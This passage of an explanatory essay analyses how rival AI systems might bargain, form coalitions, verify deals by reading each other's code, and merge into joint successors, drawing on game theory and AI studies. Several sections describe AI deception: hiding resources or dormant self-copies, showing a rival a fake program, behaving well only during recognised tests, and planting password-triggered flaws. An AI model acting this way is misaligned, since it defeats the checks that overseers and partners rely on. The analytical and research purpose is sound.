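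*Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (Torges, 2021) uses the Cuban missile crisis as an analogy. Both governments would have considered nuclear war a catastrophe, yet they came close to fighting one. Torges argues that even a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev might not have been safe, because there are several reasonable rules for choosing a deal and the two might have used different ones.

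In the earlier case, the paperclip AI would lose 0.02 by going to war and the thumbtack AI would lose 0.08. Suppose the paperclip AI demands 0.63, its share under the Nash solution, while the thumbtack AI demands 0.40 because it thinks shares should match the odds of winning. Their demands add up to 1.03, even though they agree on every fact. If neither gives up the disputed 3 per cent of the prize, they go to war and get 0.58 and 0.32.

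Torges suggests that an AI might refuse 0.37 and fight for 0.32 because it has committed itself to rejecting unfair offers so that others cannot exploit it. Its developers might have built in this commitment, or the AI might have learned it by imitating people. He cites experiments in which one person proposes how to divide some money and another can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Average offers were usually 42 to 48 per cent among Western students and ranged from 25 to 57 per cent across 15 small-scale societies. This shows that people who grow up differently learn different rules, but Torges admits that there is only weak evidence that such differences make cooperation harder.

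He also worries that AIs trained separately could start with different assumptions about each other. One might make a threat it means to carry out, while the other thinks it is bluffing. The AIs could try to agree on a common set of assumptions or a common bargaining rule, but each choice would favour one of them. They would then have to bargain over which to adopt, and might need another rule to settle that.

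Torges thinks developers could agree on a rule more easily before they build the systems, since they do not yet know which one would favour them. They could make their systems compatible or build one joint system, which amounts to a merger before the rivals exist. They would still have to agree on whose goals the joint system should serve.

The ability to make binding commitments would solve many of the problems in this section, but *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, warns that several AIs could lock in demands that are incompatible with each other. An AI that commits first can force its rival to give way, so both have a reason to hurry, and each may commit before learning that the other has.

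### Extortion and ordinary bargaining

The paperclip AI gets its 60 per cent because it could fight, so its offer carries an implicit threat. Most people would still distinguish this from extortion, such as threatening to destroy something merely to be paid for leaving it alone. If an AI is known never to give in to extortion, others have no reason to attempt it. But the AI can follow this policy only if it can recognize extortion, and two natural tests for it are unreliable.

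One test for extortion is whether the threatened party would suffer the harm even if it had no way to pay. Suppose an AI plans to build a row of mirrors that would shade its rival's solar panels, and offers to stop in return for payment. If it needs the mirrors for its own power supply, the payment compensates it for a real sacrifice, but if it designed them only to be paid for not building them, the offer is extortion. The rival sees the same plans and offer either way. To tell the difference, it must know what the first AI would have done if payment had been impossible, and the first AI has a reason to lie about that.

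An AI could pass this test by changing what it wants. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, suggest that an AI might alter its own utility function to become better at bargaining, making threats or resisting blackmail. An AI that made itself value shading its rival's panels really would build the mirrors without payment. This works only if other AIs can observe at least part of its utility function.

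The other test compares the demand with what each side would have had without the threat. If the two AIs each already own half the resources, a demand for 60 per cent backed by the threat of war looks like extortion. If nobody owns the resources yet and the AIs would otherwise fight over them, the same demand only reflects the odds of winning. If the paperclip AI sees the resources as unowned but the thumbtack AI thinks half already belong to it, the thumbtack AI will refuse on principle, and they will fight.

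The Center's agenda concerns safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the bargaining that leave every party at least as well off, however the bargaining would otherwise have gone. For instance, two AIs might agree that if their demands clash, they will accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. If they demanded 0.63 and 0.40, they could expect 0.60 and 0.40 under this agreement, instead of 0.58 and 0.32 from a real war. But AIs with less to fear from a failed negotiation may demand more and fail more often, so the improvement is safe only if both keep bargaining as though failure still meant a real war.

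## Three rivals: when alliances hold and when they break

A third AI changes the bargaining because any two can make a deal at the expense of the one left out. Suppose the paperclip AI has a strength of 40, the thumbtack AI 35 and the staple AI 25. They are competing for a prize worth 1, and each values resources in proportion to their amount. No AI is stronger than the other two together.

Game theorists assign each possible coalition a value, the total its members could secure by acting together without outside help. If a proposed split gives the members of a coalition less in total than its value, they can leave and divide the difference so that each of them gains. The core is the set of splits that give no coalition a reason to leave. It can contain many splits, one, or none.

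### If any two are sure to win

If the larger side always wins and war uses up no resources, an AI on its own has a value of 0 and any pair has a value of 1. A split in the core would have to give each pair of the paperclip, thumbtack and staple AIs at least 1 in total. The three pair totals would then add up to at least 3 and count each AI's share twice, so the three shares would have to total at least 1.5. Only 1 is available, so the core is empty.

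Every alliance can therefore lose a member to a better offer. If the paperclip and thumbtack AIs agree to take 0.5 each, the staple AI can offer the thumbtack AI 0.6 and keep 0.4. The paperclip AI, which would then get nothing, can offer the staple AI 0.5. That deal would leave out the thumbtack AI, which can make the next offer.

The Shapley value, which averages what each party adds over all the orders in which they could join, still gives an answer. The first AI to join adds nothing, the second adds 1 by turning a losing side into a winning one, and the third adds nothing because the side can already win. Each AI comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each gets one third. Dán (2025), in *Computational Game Theory*, works through the same calculation for a three-player majority vote. The paperclip AI's extra strength doesn't increase its share, because any two of the three AIs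 can win together. But equal thirds are no more stable than any other split, since two AIs could still leave and take half each.

A stable split is possible only if war would destroy at least a third of the prize. Suppose a winning pair would get a fraction v of the prize. A split is stable if every pair's combined share is at least v. Each AI belongs to two of the three pairs, so the pairs' combined shares add up to 2, and v can be at most two thirds. At exactly two thirds, only an equal split is stable. At 0.6, any split is stable if no AI has more than 0.4, because the other two then have at least the 0.6 they could win by fighting. The 40–35–25 split is then stable, since its largest share is exactly 0.4.

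### If strength only improves the odds

Now suppose that each side's win probability equals its share of the total strength. The paperclip AI has a value of 0.40 alone, 0.75 with the thumbtack AI and 0.65 with the staple AI, while the thumbtack and staple AIs together have a value of 0.60. The 40–35–25 split gives every coalition exactly its value. It is the only split in the core, because any other would give some AI less than it could expect from fighting the other two. The Shapley value is the same, since each AI adds its own strength to any coalition it joins.

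The AIs and their strengths have not changed, so the difference comes entirely from how strength affects the chance of winning. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) studies power struggles between three members of a ruling group, using a formula that covers both cases. If the attackers have a combined strength of a and the defenders d, the attackers win with probability aᵅ/(aᵅ + dᵅ). When α is 1, each side's chance of winning is proportional to its strength. As α rises, the stronger side becomes more likely to win, until it is almost certain to.

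| α | Paperclip + thumbtack | Paperclip + staple | Thumbtack + staple | Damage from war needed for a stable split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 | none |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 23% |
| Larger side always wins | 1 | 1 | 1 | 33% |

The middle columns show each pair's chance of beating the remaining AI. The last column shows how much of the prize a war must destroy for the pairs' values to add up to 2 or less.

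Proportional odds are a borderline case. If war consumes no resources, giving the larger side even slightly better than proportional odds empties the core. Skaperdas (1998) reached a similar result in *On the Formation of Alliances in Conflict and Contests*, where two of three players ally against the third only if combining their strength brings increasing returns. Nobody knows what α would be in a war between AIs. It might be high if a small lead in finding software flaws let one side disable the other's computers, and lower if the war were long and depended on factory output.

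### Allies who expect betrayal

The core assumes that winning partners will divide the prize as they agreed. If they cannot rely on this, an alliance may be too dangerous to join. Suppose the larger side always wins, and the thumbtack and staple AIs defeat the paperclip AI. The thumbtack AI is stronger than the staple AI, so it can then take everything. The staple AI foresees this and refuses to join. The weaker partner in each of the other pairs has the same reason to refuse, so all three AIs stay at peace.

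Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006), in *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, find that when members cannot make binding promises, coalitions of three can be self-enforcing but coalitions of two generally cannot. They conclude that juntas of three should be more common than juntas of two. A three-way split can therefore last because its members distrust each other, and it would collapse if any two of them could make binding promises.

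Polborn and Polborn find that this protection is fragile when the weaker side has some chance of winning. In their model, peace gives each party a share equal to its strength, and two allies that win a war can then fight each other for the whole prize. If α is 2 and war does no damage, the formula gives these expected results for the three AIs.

| | Paperclip AI | Thumbtack AI | Staple AI |
|---|---|---|---|
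| Peace | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Thumbtack and staple AIs attack the paperclip AI | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Paperclip and staple AIs attack the thumbtack AI | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Paperclip and thumbtack AIs attack the staple AI | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.10 |

The thumbtack AI would most like to join the staple AI in attacking the paperclip AI, but the staple AI does better in peace. The thumbtack AI can turn to the paperclip AI instead, and both gain by attacking the staple AI, even though each knows it will have to fight the other afterwards. If the staple AI sees this coming, it may accept the thumbtack AI's offer, which gives it 0.23 rather than the 0.10 it would get if the other two attacked it.

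With α at 8, no pair would agree to attack, because the weaker partner's chance of final victory would be smaller than its share in peace. But the thumbtack AI can attack the paperclip AI on its own. The staple AI then has about a 6 per cent chance of final victory if it joins the thumbtack AI, and about 3 per cent if it waits to fight the winner. So it joins, although it would have preferred peace, and the thumbtack AI has a 90 per cent chance of final victory.

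Equal strength would not secure peace either. If the three AIs were equally strong and α were 2, any pair would have a 0.8 chance of winning, and each partner would then have an even chance in the war between them. That gives each partner 0.4, compared with a third in peace. Polborn and Polborn find stable peace only in a small set of cases, where α is neither very low nor very high and the three parties usually differ clearly in strength.

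The destructiveness of war can make a trio less stable. In one of Polborn and Polborn's examples, the parties have strengths of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, α is 2.2, and peace holds if war destroys nothing. They then add damage that is greatest when the two sides are evenly matched. The strongest party attacks the weakest, which it can defeat with little damage, and the middle party stays out. The two survivors remain at peace because a war between them would destroy too much. The attack raises the strongest party's expected payoff from 0.50 to about 0.52.

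This differs from the earlier result, in which damage made a stable split easier to find. That calculation assumed that partners would always keep their promises, so damage only reduced what they could win. Here damage also gives the survivors a reason not to betray each other.

Allies may also hold back effort during the war. Konishi and Pan (2021), in *Endogenous Alliances in Survival Contests*, cite an earlier proof that no alliance forms among three players competing for an indivisible prize if one ally's effort can simply replace another's. They find that alliances can form when the allies' efforts are moderately complementary. An AI good at attacking networks might therefore benefit from allying with one that controlled factories. *Endogenous group formation in experimental contests* (2015), a laboratory study of three-player contests, reports that weakly motivated players have reason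 to join an alliance and let others do the work, so strongly motivated players prefer to stand alone.

### Small coalitions and the balance of power

The political scientist William Riker argued in the 1960s that when one side's gain is the other's loss, people form coalitions just large enough to be sure of winning. An extra member would take a share of the prize without making victory more certain. If any two of the three AIs would be sure to win together, Riker's principle predicts that two will ally and leave out the third.

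The principle does not determine which two AIs would ally. If partners divided the prize in proportion to their strength, the thumbtack AI would get 35/60, or 0.58, by joining the staple AI, but only 0.47 by joining the paperclip AI. The staple AI would get 0.42 with the thumbtack AI and 0.38 with the paperclip AI. These two would therefore choose each other, and the paperclip AI, the strongest of the three, would get nothing. *Minimal winning coalitions in weighted-majority voting games* describes a similar reversal among voters, whose bargaining power usually falls as their weight falls but rises for some minimal winning coalitions.

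Parliaments provide most of the evidence. *Coalition Formation Theories Revisited* (2006) used data from nine countries to test the idea that parties join whichever coalition gives them the most voting power. This idea produced the fewest correct predictions, and even its improved versions did worse than Riker's principle or a theory that also accounts for how close the parties' policies are. That supports minimum size as a better guide than voting power, though many governments fall short of a majority or are larger than they need to be. Parliaments have fixed rules and regular elections, so a party that joins the wrong coalition usually survives to bargain again.

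Balance-of-power theory concerns states that have no such protection. According to Defense Priorities' *Grand Strategy* (2024), states resist any rival that threatens to become overwhelmingly powerful, either by building up their own strength or by forming alliances. This theory also suggests that the thumbtack and staple AIs would ally against the paperclip AI, and Skaperdas likewise finds that weaker players tend to ally against the strongest. But Riker's theory and balance-of-power theory differ about what the allies should do next. Riker's coalition would try to take the whole prize, whereas under balance-of-power theory a staple AI that cared about its survival would want to contain the paperclip AI without destroying it, because the paperclip AI is its best protection against the thumbtack AI.

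The historical record only partly supports the theory. Levy (2022), in *Research Agenda*, summarizes work with William Thompson that found great powers generally balanced against would-be dominant states in Europe over the last five centuries, but not against dominant naval powers. Balancing failed in ancient China during the Warring States period, which ended when Qin conquered its rivals.

Rome's Second Triumvirate, an alliance between Octavian, Mark Antony and Lepidus, did not follow balance-of-power theory. Polborn and Polborn describe Lepidus as clearly the weakest and the other two as about equally powerful. After several years of peace, Octavian moved against Lepidus in 36 BC while Antony stayed out. Octavian then turned on Antony and won. Under the theory, Antony should have defended Lepidus, whose removal left him alone with a stronger rival.

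In Polborn and Polborn's model, a party nearly as strong as the attacker can rationally stay out, because joining the weak side risks defeat in the first war. But if war destroys nothing, α must be between about 1.2 and 2 for the strongest party to attack one rival while the other stays out. They also use the Triumvirate to motivate the model, so its fit with that case illustrates the model but doesn't independently test it.

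### Merging two AIs or all three

A binding merger of all three AIs would end the cycle of offers even though the core is empty, because no pair could break away once all three had handed everything to a joint successor. However, the merger does not determine the split, and any two can still leave before the handover.

Suppose any two AIs would be sure to beat the third, war would destroy a tenth of the prize, and each pair is equally likely to form. Each AI then has a two-thirds chance of being in the winning pair and getting 0.45, so it expects 0.30. A three-way merger with equal weights, in which the successor divides resources equally, would give it 0.33. All three should prefer the merger, but only before any pair has formed. Two AIs that already have a deal worth 0.45 each would get less if they admitted the third. The paperclip AI might also hold out for shares of 40, 35 and 25, especially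 if it believes the odds of victory are closer to proportional.

If the paperclip and thumbtack AIs merge before the staple AI can join them, the harm to the staple AI depends on α. The table compares the staple AI's Shapley value when all three AIs are separate with its chance of winning against the merged pair.

| How strength turns into victory | Staple AI's Shapley value before the merger | Its chance against the merged pair |
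|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| α = 2 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Larger side always wins | 0.33 | 0 |

The staple AI loses nothing if the odds are proportional. In the other two cases, it loses the chance to play its rivals off against each other and must bargain alone with a much stronger opponent. In the last case, if a war would still destroy a tenth of the prize, the Nash solution would give the staple AI 0.05 of the prize for settling peacefully.

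Mergers also remove the fear of betrayal that can keep three rivals at peace. When α is 2, the staple AI would refuse an alliance with the thumbtack AI because it would expect only 0.23. A merger that divided the proceeds in proportion to strength would give the staple AI an expected 0.29 and the thumbtack AI 0.40, both better than peace. So the ability to make binding deals, which helps two rivals avoid war, can encourage two of three rivals to start one.

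### The last two blocs

Dai's limit of two blocs applies only to minds that need a trusted third party to police their mergers, not to AIs that can inspect a joint successor themselves. Even among minds that need a third party, merging could stop at three blocs. If the paperclip and thumbtack AIs want to combine, only the staple AI can act as the third party. The merger may ruin it, so it has reason to refuse, or to falsely report that one of them cheated. The other two could promise it a guaranteed share in return for an honest inspection, but they would have to keep that promise after it had lost its power to object. The problem is smaller when there are many minds. If two of a hundred equally strong minds merge, their bloc has only 2 per cent of the total strength, so an outsider has little to fear from certifying the merger.

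Two remaining blocs might still fight each other. In Polborn and Polborn's model, if war destroys nothing and α is above 1, the stronger of two survivors always attacks, because its chance of winning is higher than its share in peace. With strengths of 60 and 40 and α at 2, the stronger bloc has a 0.69 chance of winning and a 0.60 share in peace. It would prefer peace only if war destroyed more than about 13 per cent of the prize.

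In the model, the weaker bloc cannot avoid war by giving up resources. Two real blocs could move the border so that the stronger one had a 0.69 share, as in ordinary two-party bargaining. But if the resources it gained also made it stronger, its chance of winning a war would rise above 0.8, and it could demand more.

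## Two programs that read each other's code: verifying a deal

Two AIs may be able to make promises credible in a way that states cannot, because each might be able to read the program that determines what the other will do. Suppose the paperclip and thumbtack AIs have agreed to disarm. Each can either disarm or secretly keep its weapons, and neither learns the other's choice until it is too late to respond. The table gives the paperclip AI's payoff first.

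| | Thumbtack AI disarms | Thumbtack AI keeps its weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclip AI disarms | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Paperclip AI keeps its weapons | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each AI gets 1 more by keeping its weapons, whatever its rival does, so both keep them and get 0. This is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which the players meet only once and each gains by defecting, even though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

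*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) lets players submit programs instead of moves, and each program can read the other's code before choosing a move. One such program cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both AIs submit this program, both disarm and get 2. If only one submits it, that AI keeps its weapons and the other gets at most 0. Neither AI can therefore gain by changing only its own program, and Tennenholtz calls such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

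He proves a general version for other games. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to, however well it responds. If the players can produce an outcome that gives each of them at least its threat point, some program equilibrium leads to that outcome. The program contains everyone's agreed move and a punishment for each player, which it carries out if that player submits a different text.

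In the earlier example, war was worth 0.55 to the paperclip AI and 0.35 to the thumbtack AI. Programs of this kind could enforce any split that gave the paperclip AI between 0.55 and 0.65, but they don't help the AIs choose one. If the paperclip AI submits a program that gives it 0.64, and the thumbtack AI submits one that gives the paperclip AI 0.56, the texts differ, so the AIs go to war.

### Proving that the other side will cooperate

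Matching texts is also fragile, since one extra space would make two otherwise identical programs defect. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) trace the matching program to work from the 1980s and expect its users to split into hostile cliques. Programs could carry a list of approved partners, but someone would have to anticipate every acceptable partner.

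Their alternative, FairBot, looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. If its system of logic proves only true statements, nobody can exploit it. The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each needs a proof about the other before it will cooperate, so mutual defection seems as consistent as mutual cooperation.

In fact they cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb showed that a system of logic that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P itself. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If P has a proof, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate and P will be true. The system can prove this from the two programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P. Both FairBots find that proof and cooperate.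 The argument does not depend on how the programs are written, so it also works for FairBots in different programming languages.

FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, earning 2 when it could have earned 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but it exploits programs that always cooperate.

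No real program can search through every possible proof, so Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) studies programs that look only for proofs up to a fixed length. Two FairBots of this kind still cooperate if the limit is high enough. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), Critch, Dennis and Russell describe programs with limited searches that seem bound to defect against each other but cooperate, and others that seem bound to cooperate but defect. They also list ten open problems in the field, which they call open-source game theory.

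Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, solved one of these problems for a particular system of logic. A suspicious program defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. Its trusting opponent cooperates unless it finds a proof that the suspicious program defects. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length, so either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, the trusting program would defect, and the suspicious program would have proved, falsely, that its opponent cooperates. Both searches therefore fail, so the suspicious program defects, and the trusting one cooperates and gets −1.

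An AI that disarms unless it can prove its rival is cheating may therefore lose, even if it has read all of the rival's code.

### Running the other program

Proofs may not be available for the AI systems that matter most. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) that proving things about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. A program could instead run its opponent's code to see what it does, but if each program starts by running the other, neither ever finishes.

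*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this by having the program cooperate outright with some small probability. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent's play against it and copies the move. If the probability is 5 per cent and two such programs meet, each step in the chain of simulations has a 5 per cent chance of being the last, so the chain takes 20 steps on average. It always ends with a program that cooperates, and every program before it copies that move, so both players cooperate.

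Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program cooperates 5 per cent of the time and loses 0.05 on average. The defector gets 0.15 on average, when it could have had 2 by cooperating. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

| Program | Against a reworded copy of itself | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects |
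|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Oesterheld's program | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates 5% of the time |

Two AIs could cooperate even if one used Oesterheld's program and the other a proof-based program, as *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows. However, according to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld's simulation method does not work in general for three or more players, and with two players it can enforce fewer outcomes than exact matching. But exact matching is designed to punish a player who deviates alone, so two of three AIs might still gain by changing their programs together.

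### Language models write the programs

People wrote all these programs by hand. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models could understand such programs and write their own. To test understanding, the researchers took 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public library and had models read each strategy's code and predict whether it would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84 per cent when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models made more mistakes on strategies that involved chance.

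Suppose the two AIs used a check that was right 88 per cent of the time about honest and dishonest programs alike, and both kept their weapons if either program failed. If its rival was honest and sure to pass, an honest AI would expect 0.88 × 2 = 1.76 and a cheat 0.12 × 3 = 0.36, so even an imperfect check would make honesty the better choice. However, none of the 239 strategies had been written to fool the model reading them. A cheating AI could write thousands of programs, try them on its own copy of the checker, and submit one that passed. If it found one that always passed, it would expect 3 from cheating.

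In the second part of the study, copies of the language model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages, each a ten-round game between the programs. The programs could read each other's code, and between stages each model could read its opponent's last program and write a new one. The researchers told some models to maximize their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive where it helped. They ran every pairing ten times in two games, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game about collecting coins on a grid.

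The deceptive models did not do much better than their opponents. Programs read their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs also became simpler, and many ended up as versions of tit for tat. The models still responded to each other, but mostly by adjusting their programs between stages rather than by writing programs that read code during play. Another language model, acting as judge, found that only about 10 per cent of the later programs had no link to the opponent's previous one.

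Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average scores to simulate a population in which successful types became more common. In the coin game, the models that simply maximized their score took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative models was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

These results are only weak evidence that one-shot deals such as disarmament would work. In a repeated game, tit for tat can sustain cooperation even if nobody can read any code, because a player that defects can expect punishment in later rounds. But an AI that disarms while its rival secretly keeps its weapons may be unable to punish the rival.

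In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also have language models write programs in response to other programs. Their method repeatedly revises a program using its score and tests of whether it runs. They report that the method solves several standard coordination games and a cooperative foraging task, but partners in such games have much less reason to cheat than rivals do.

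They chose readable code because neural networks are poorly suited to being exchanged. A network consists of millions or billions of numbers, and very different sets of numbers can produce the same behaviour. Feeding one network's numbers into another takes a lot of computation, and it is unclear how the receiving network should use them.

In *Parametric Open Source Games*, Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026) work out what could happen if networks did respond to each other's numbers. Each player adjusts its own numbers step by step to increase its own payoff. Whether this leads to cooperation depends on how much a change in one player's numbers affects its rival's behaviour compared with its own behaviour. In the disarmament game, an AI loses 1 for each unit increase in its own probability of disarming and gains 3 for each unit increase in its rival's. Selfish adjustments therefore lead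 towards disarmament if the rival's response is more than a third as large as the AI's own change.

### Partial and faked transparency

Real AIs would probably know only part of each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues studied this with eight fixed programs and the payoffs in the disarmament table. Each program received the probability that it was facing each of the eight, and cooperated if the total probability of acceptable opponents was high enough. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that these probabilities removed.

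Full cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. When programs required 80 per cent confidence and learned about each other's behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at 47 per cent transparency, but every simulated population reached full cooperation at 48 per cent. Programs that required 50 per cent confidence needed 14 per cent transparency, or 7 per cent if they learned about the structure of each other's code instead. Programs that required certainty needed complete transparency.

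The exact figures depend on the eight programs, and the results of some pairings depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. When the researchers assumed the opposite answer to that problem, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold.

Duclaux and colleagues also prove that some kinds of transparency are useless. Suppose each player can always replace its program with another that looks the same to its opponent but makes whatever move the player wants. Then the only possible outcomes in which neither player randomizes are those of the original game without code-reading. In the disarmament game, both AIs would keep their weapons.

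An AI that controls its own computers might be able to make such a replacement, showing its rival a peaceful program while running a different one. If the rival insisted on testing the program that was actually running, the AI might recognize the tests and behave well only during them. Duclaux and colleagues note that a program tested on a fixed set of inputs can behave in any way on other inputs, and connect this to the worry that AI systems may notice when people are evaluating them. Oesterheld's program has the same weakness, since a rival that could tell a simulation from the real game would cooperate only in the simulation.

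### Checking a successor while building it

Dai's joint successor avoids part of this problem. A running AI may be too complicated for an outsider to understand, and it has a history that its rival did not see. When two AIs build a successor together, they can choose a design that is easy to inspect, and they can reject any part that either of them does not understand. Each can also build the successor from the agreed files on its own machines, and they can compare the two results digit by digit before switching either on. This does not require them to reveal their military secrets, as inspecting each other might.

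The check is much less reliable if one AI is more capable than the other. The stronger AI could propose a component with a flaw that the weaker one cannot find. Testing alone would probably miss it. If the flaw affects one situation in a million, the successor has a 99 per cent chance of passing 10,000 randomly chosen tests. If only a long secret password triggers the flaw, no realistic number of random tests would reveal it. The weaker AI should therefore insist on a design simple enough for it to understand completely, even if that makes the successor less capable.

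Even if the successor is perfect, its parents may not have handed over everything. Suppose the two AIs agree on a 60–40 merger, but the paperclip AI secretly keeps a tenth of all resources. The successor divides the remaining 0.9, giving 0.54 to paperclips and 0.36 to thumbtacks. With its hidden tenth, the paperclip AI gets 0.64. If it hid more than an eighth of all resources, thumbtacks would get less than 0.35, and the thumbtack AI would have done better to fight.

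The parents could program the successor to punish this by seizing the hidden tenth if it found it, and then making no paperclips. An AI that cares only about its average share would then do better by being honest if the successor had more than a one in sixteen chance of finding the store, since 15/16 × 0.64 = 0.60. But this rule would give the thumbtack AI a reason to plant a fake store so that the successor would blame the paperclip AI.

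A copy of an AI is just a file, so it is easier to hide than a factory or a power station. A parent could store one on an obscure computer and set it to start years later, when the successor had stopped looking. To rule this out, each AI would have to search all of its rival's machines, and would again face the problem of inspecting an existing system. The successor could also protect itself by keeping control of so much computing power and industry that a surviving copy could do little.

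### Networks without a utility function

The AIs also need to know what the successor should want, but they may have no explicit utility functions to average. Training adjusts a neural network's numbers until the network behaves as its developers intend, and those numbers hold its knowledge, its skills and any goals it has. Developers may train it with a reward, but the reward is outside the network, and the trained network may not pursue it.

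It may not be possible to work out a utility function from the network's choices. Suppose a network chooses paperclips over thumbtacks, thumbtacks over staples, and staples over paperclips. No utility function fits these choices, because each product would have to score higher than itself. Without a utility function for this network, a weighted average of its utility function and another's would be meaningless.

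In forum discussions, Dai replied that AIs might isolate the parts of their networks that judge outcomes and average those instead. If those parts were too tangled with the rest of the network, he would expect these AIs to be outcompeted by others that were nearly as intelligent and could merge because their goals were separable. He also expects AIs that improve themselves to end up with some explicit representation of their values, since this would protect them from manipulation and from gradual changes in what they want.

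However, competition and self-improvement could take a long time, and two AIs close to war may have to make a deal with the networks they already have. Isolating the judging parts would also create a new risk, because each part may be reliable only for outcomes similar to those in its training data. A successor that searched for the highest combined score might find a strange outcome that both parts scored too highly and neither parent wanted.

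Dai's other reply is that AIs could negotiate a successor without any utility functions. They would agree on a compromise between their values and build a successor with those values. He compares this to two people having and raising children together, though he expects it to be much easier and more effective for AIs. For example, the paperclip and thumbtack AIs could collect 1,000 difficult decisions, let the paperclip AI settle 600 and the thumbtack AI 400, and train the successor on the answers.

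This makes a merger possible for a much wider range of minds, but "60 per cent" becomes less precise. The paperclip AI might settle 600 minor decisions while its rival settled the 400 that mattered most. The successor might also learn all 1,000 answers and then apply them to new situations in a way that favoured one parent. Dai suspects that AIs with simple values, such as maximizing paperclips, would have an advantage in such negotiations. A simple goal is easier to state and easier to verify in the successor.

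### Averaging two networks

The closest existing technique is to average the numbers inside two networks. Engineers call these numbers weights, but "parameters" avoids confusion with the weights in a deal. In *Rewarded soups* (2023), researchers train copies of one model on different rewards and then average the copies' parameters. For two copies, the formula is:

θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two lists of parameters, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. If a parameter is 2 in the first copy and 1 in the second, setting λ to 0.6 makes it 1.6 in the new model.

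The method requires little training. Suppose a developer wants eleven models that strike different balances between short answers and thorough ones. Training each separately would take eleven runs, but averaging needs only two, one for each extreme. *Rewarded soups* concludes from experiments on several large tasks that averaging is an efficient way to reach Pareto optimal results, and that it can reduce the harm from a badly chosen reward. Such experiments can compare an averaged model only with models that somebody has trained, so they do not rule out a better one that nobody has trained yet.

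The copies have to start from the same model because a parameter's effect depends on the other parameters. For example, a tiny network of two units can remove the minus sign from a number. Each unit multiplies the input by its own parameter and replaces any negative result with zero, and the network then adds the two results.

| | Parameter of unit 1 | Parameter of unit 2 | Output for 5 | Output for −5 |
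|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1 | −1 | 5 | 5 |
| Network B | −1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Average of A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Networks A and B do exactly the same thing, but their units have swapped roles, so their average is useless. Copies of one trained model usually avoid this because their units keep roughly the same roles during a little further training. Two rival AIs that different companies had trained from scratch would not have matching units. Rivals built from the same openly published model might have them, if neither had changed too much since.

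Even then, averaging parameters is different from averaging goals. Suppose one network gives every factory to paperclips, another gives none, and their outputs change in proportion to their parameters. An average with λ at 0.6 would give paperclips 60 per cent of the factories, which is the mix Alexander described. A successor that maximized a weighted sum would allocate the factories differently if both AIs valued resources in proportion to their amount. But if one network steers left around a rock and the other steers right, their average could steer straight into it. The outputs of large networks do not change in proportion to their parameters, so a λ of 0.6 does not guarantee either AI any particular share.

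*Rewarded soups* also involves no bargaining. One developer owns all the copies, can choose any λ, and can go back to the originals if the result is bad. Two rivals would have to agree on λ, reveal their parameters before averaging them, and then give up their originals. Once the paperclip AI had the thumbtack AI's parameters, it could run a private copy, test which threats worked on it, and then refuse to merge.

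## Consensus-1: rival AIs make a deal in two published scenarios

In two published scenarios, rival AI systems face these problems and make a deal anyway. Both are fiction written as forecasts. They show what well-informed people find plausible, but they are not evidence that such a deal will happen.

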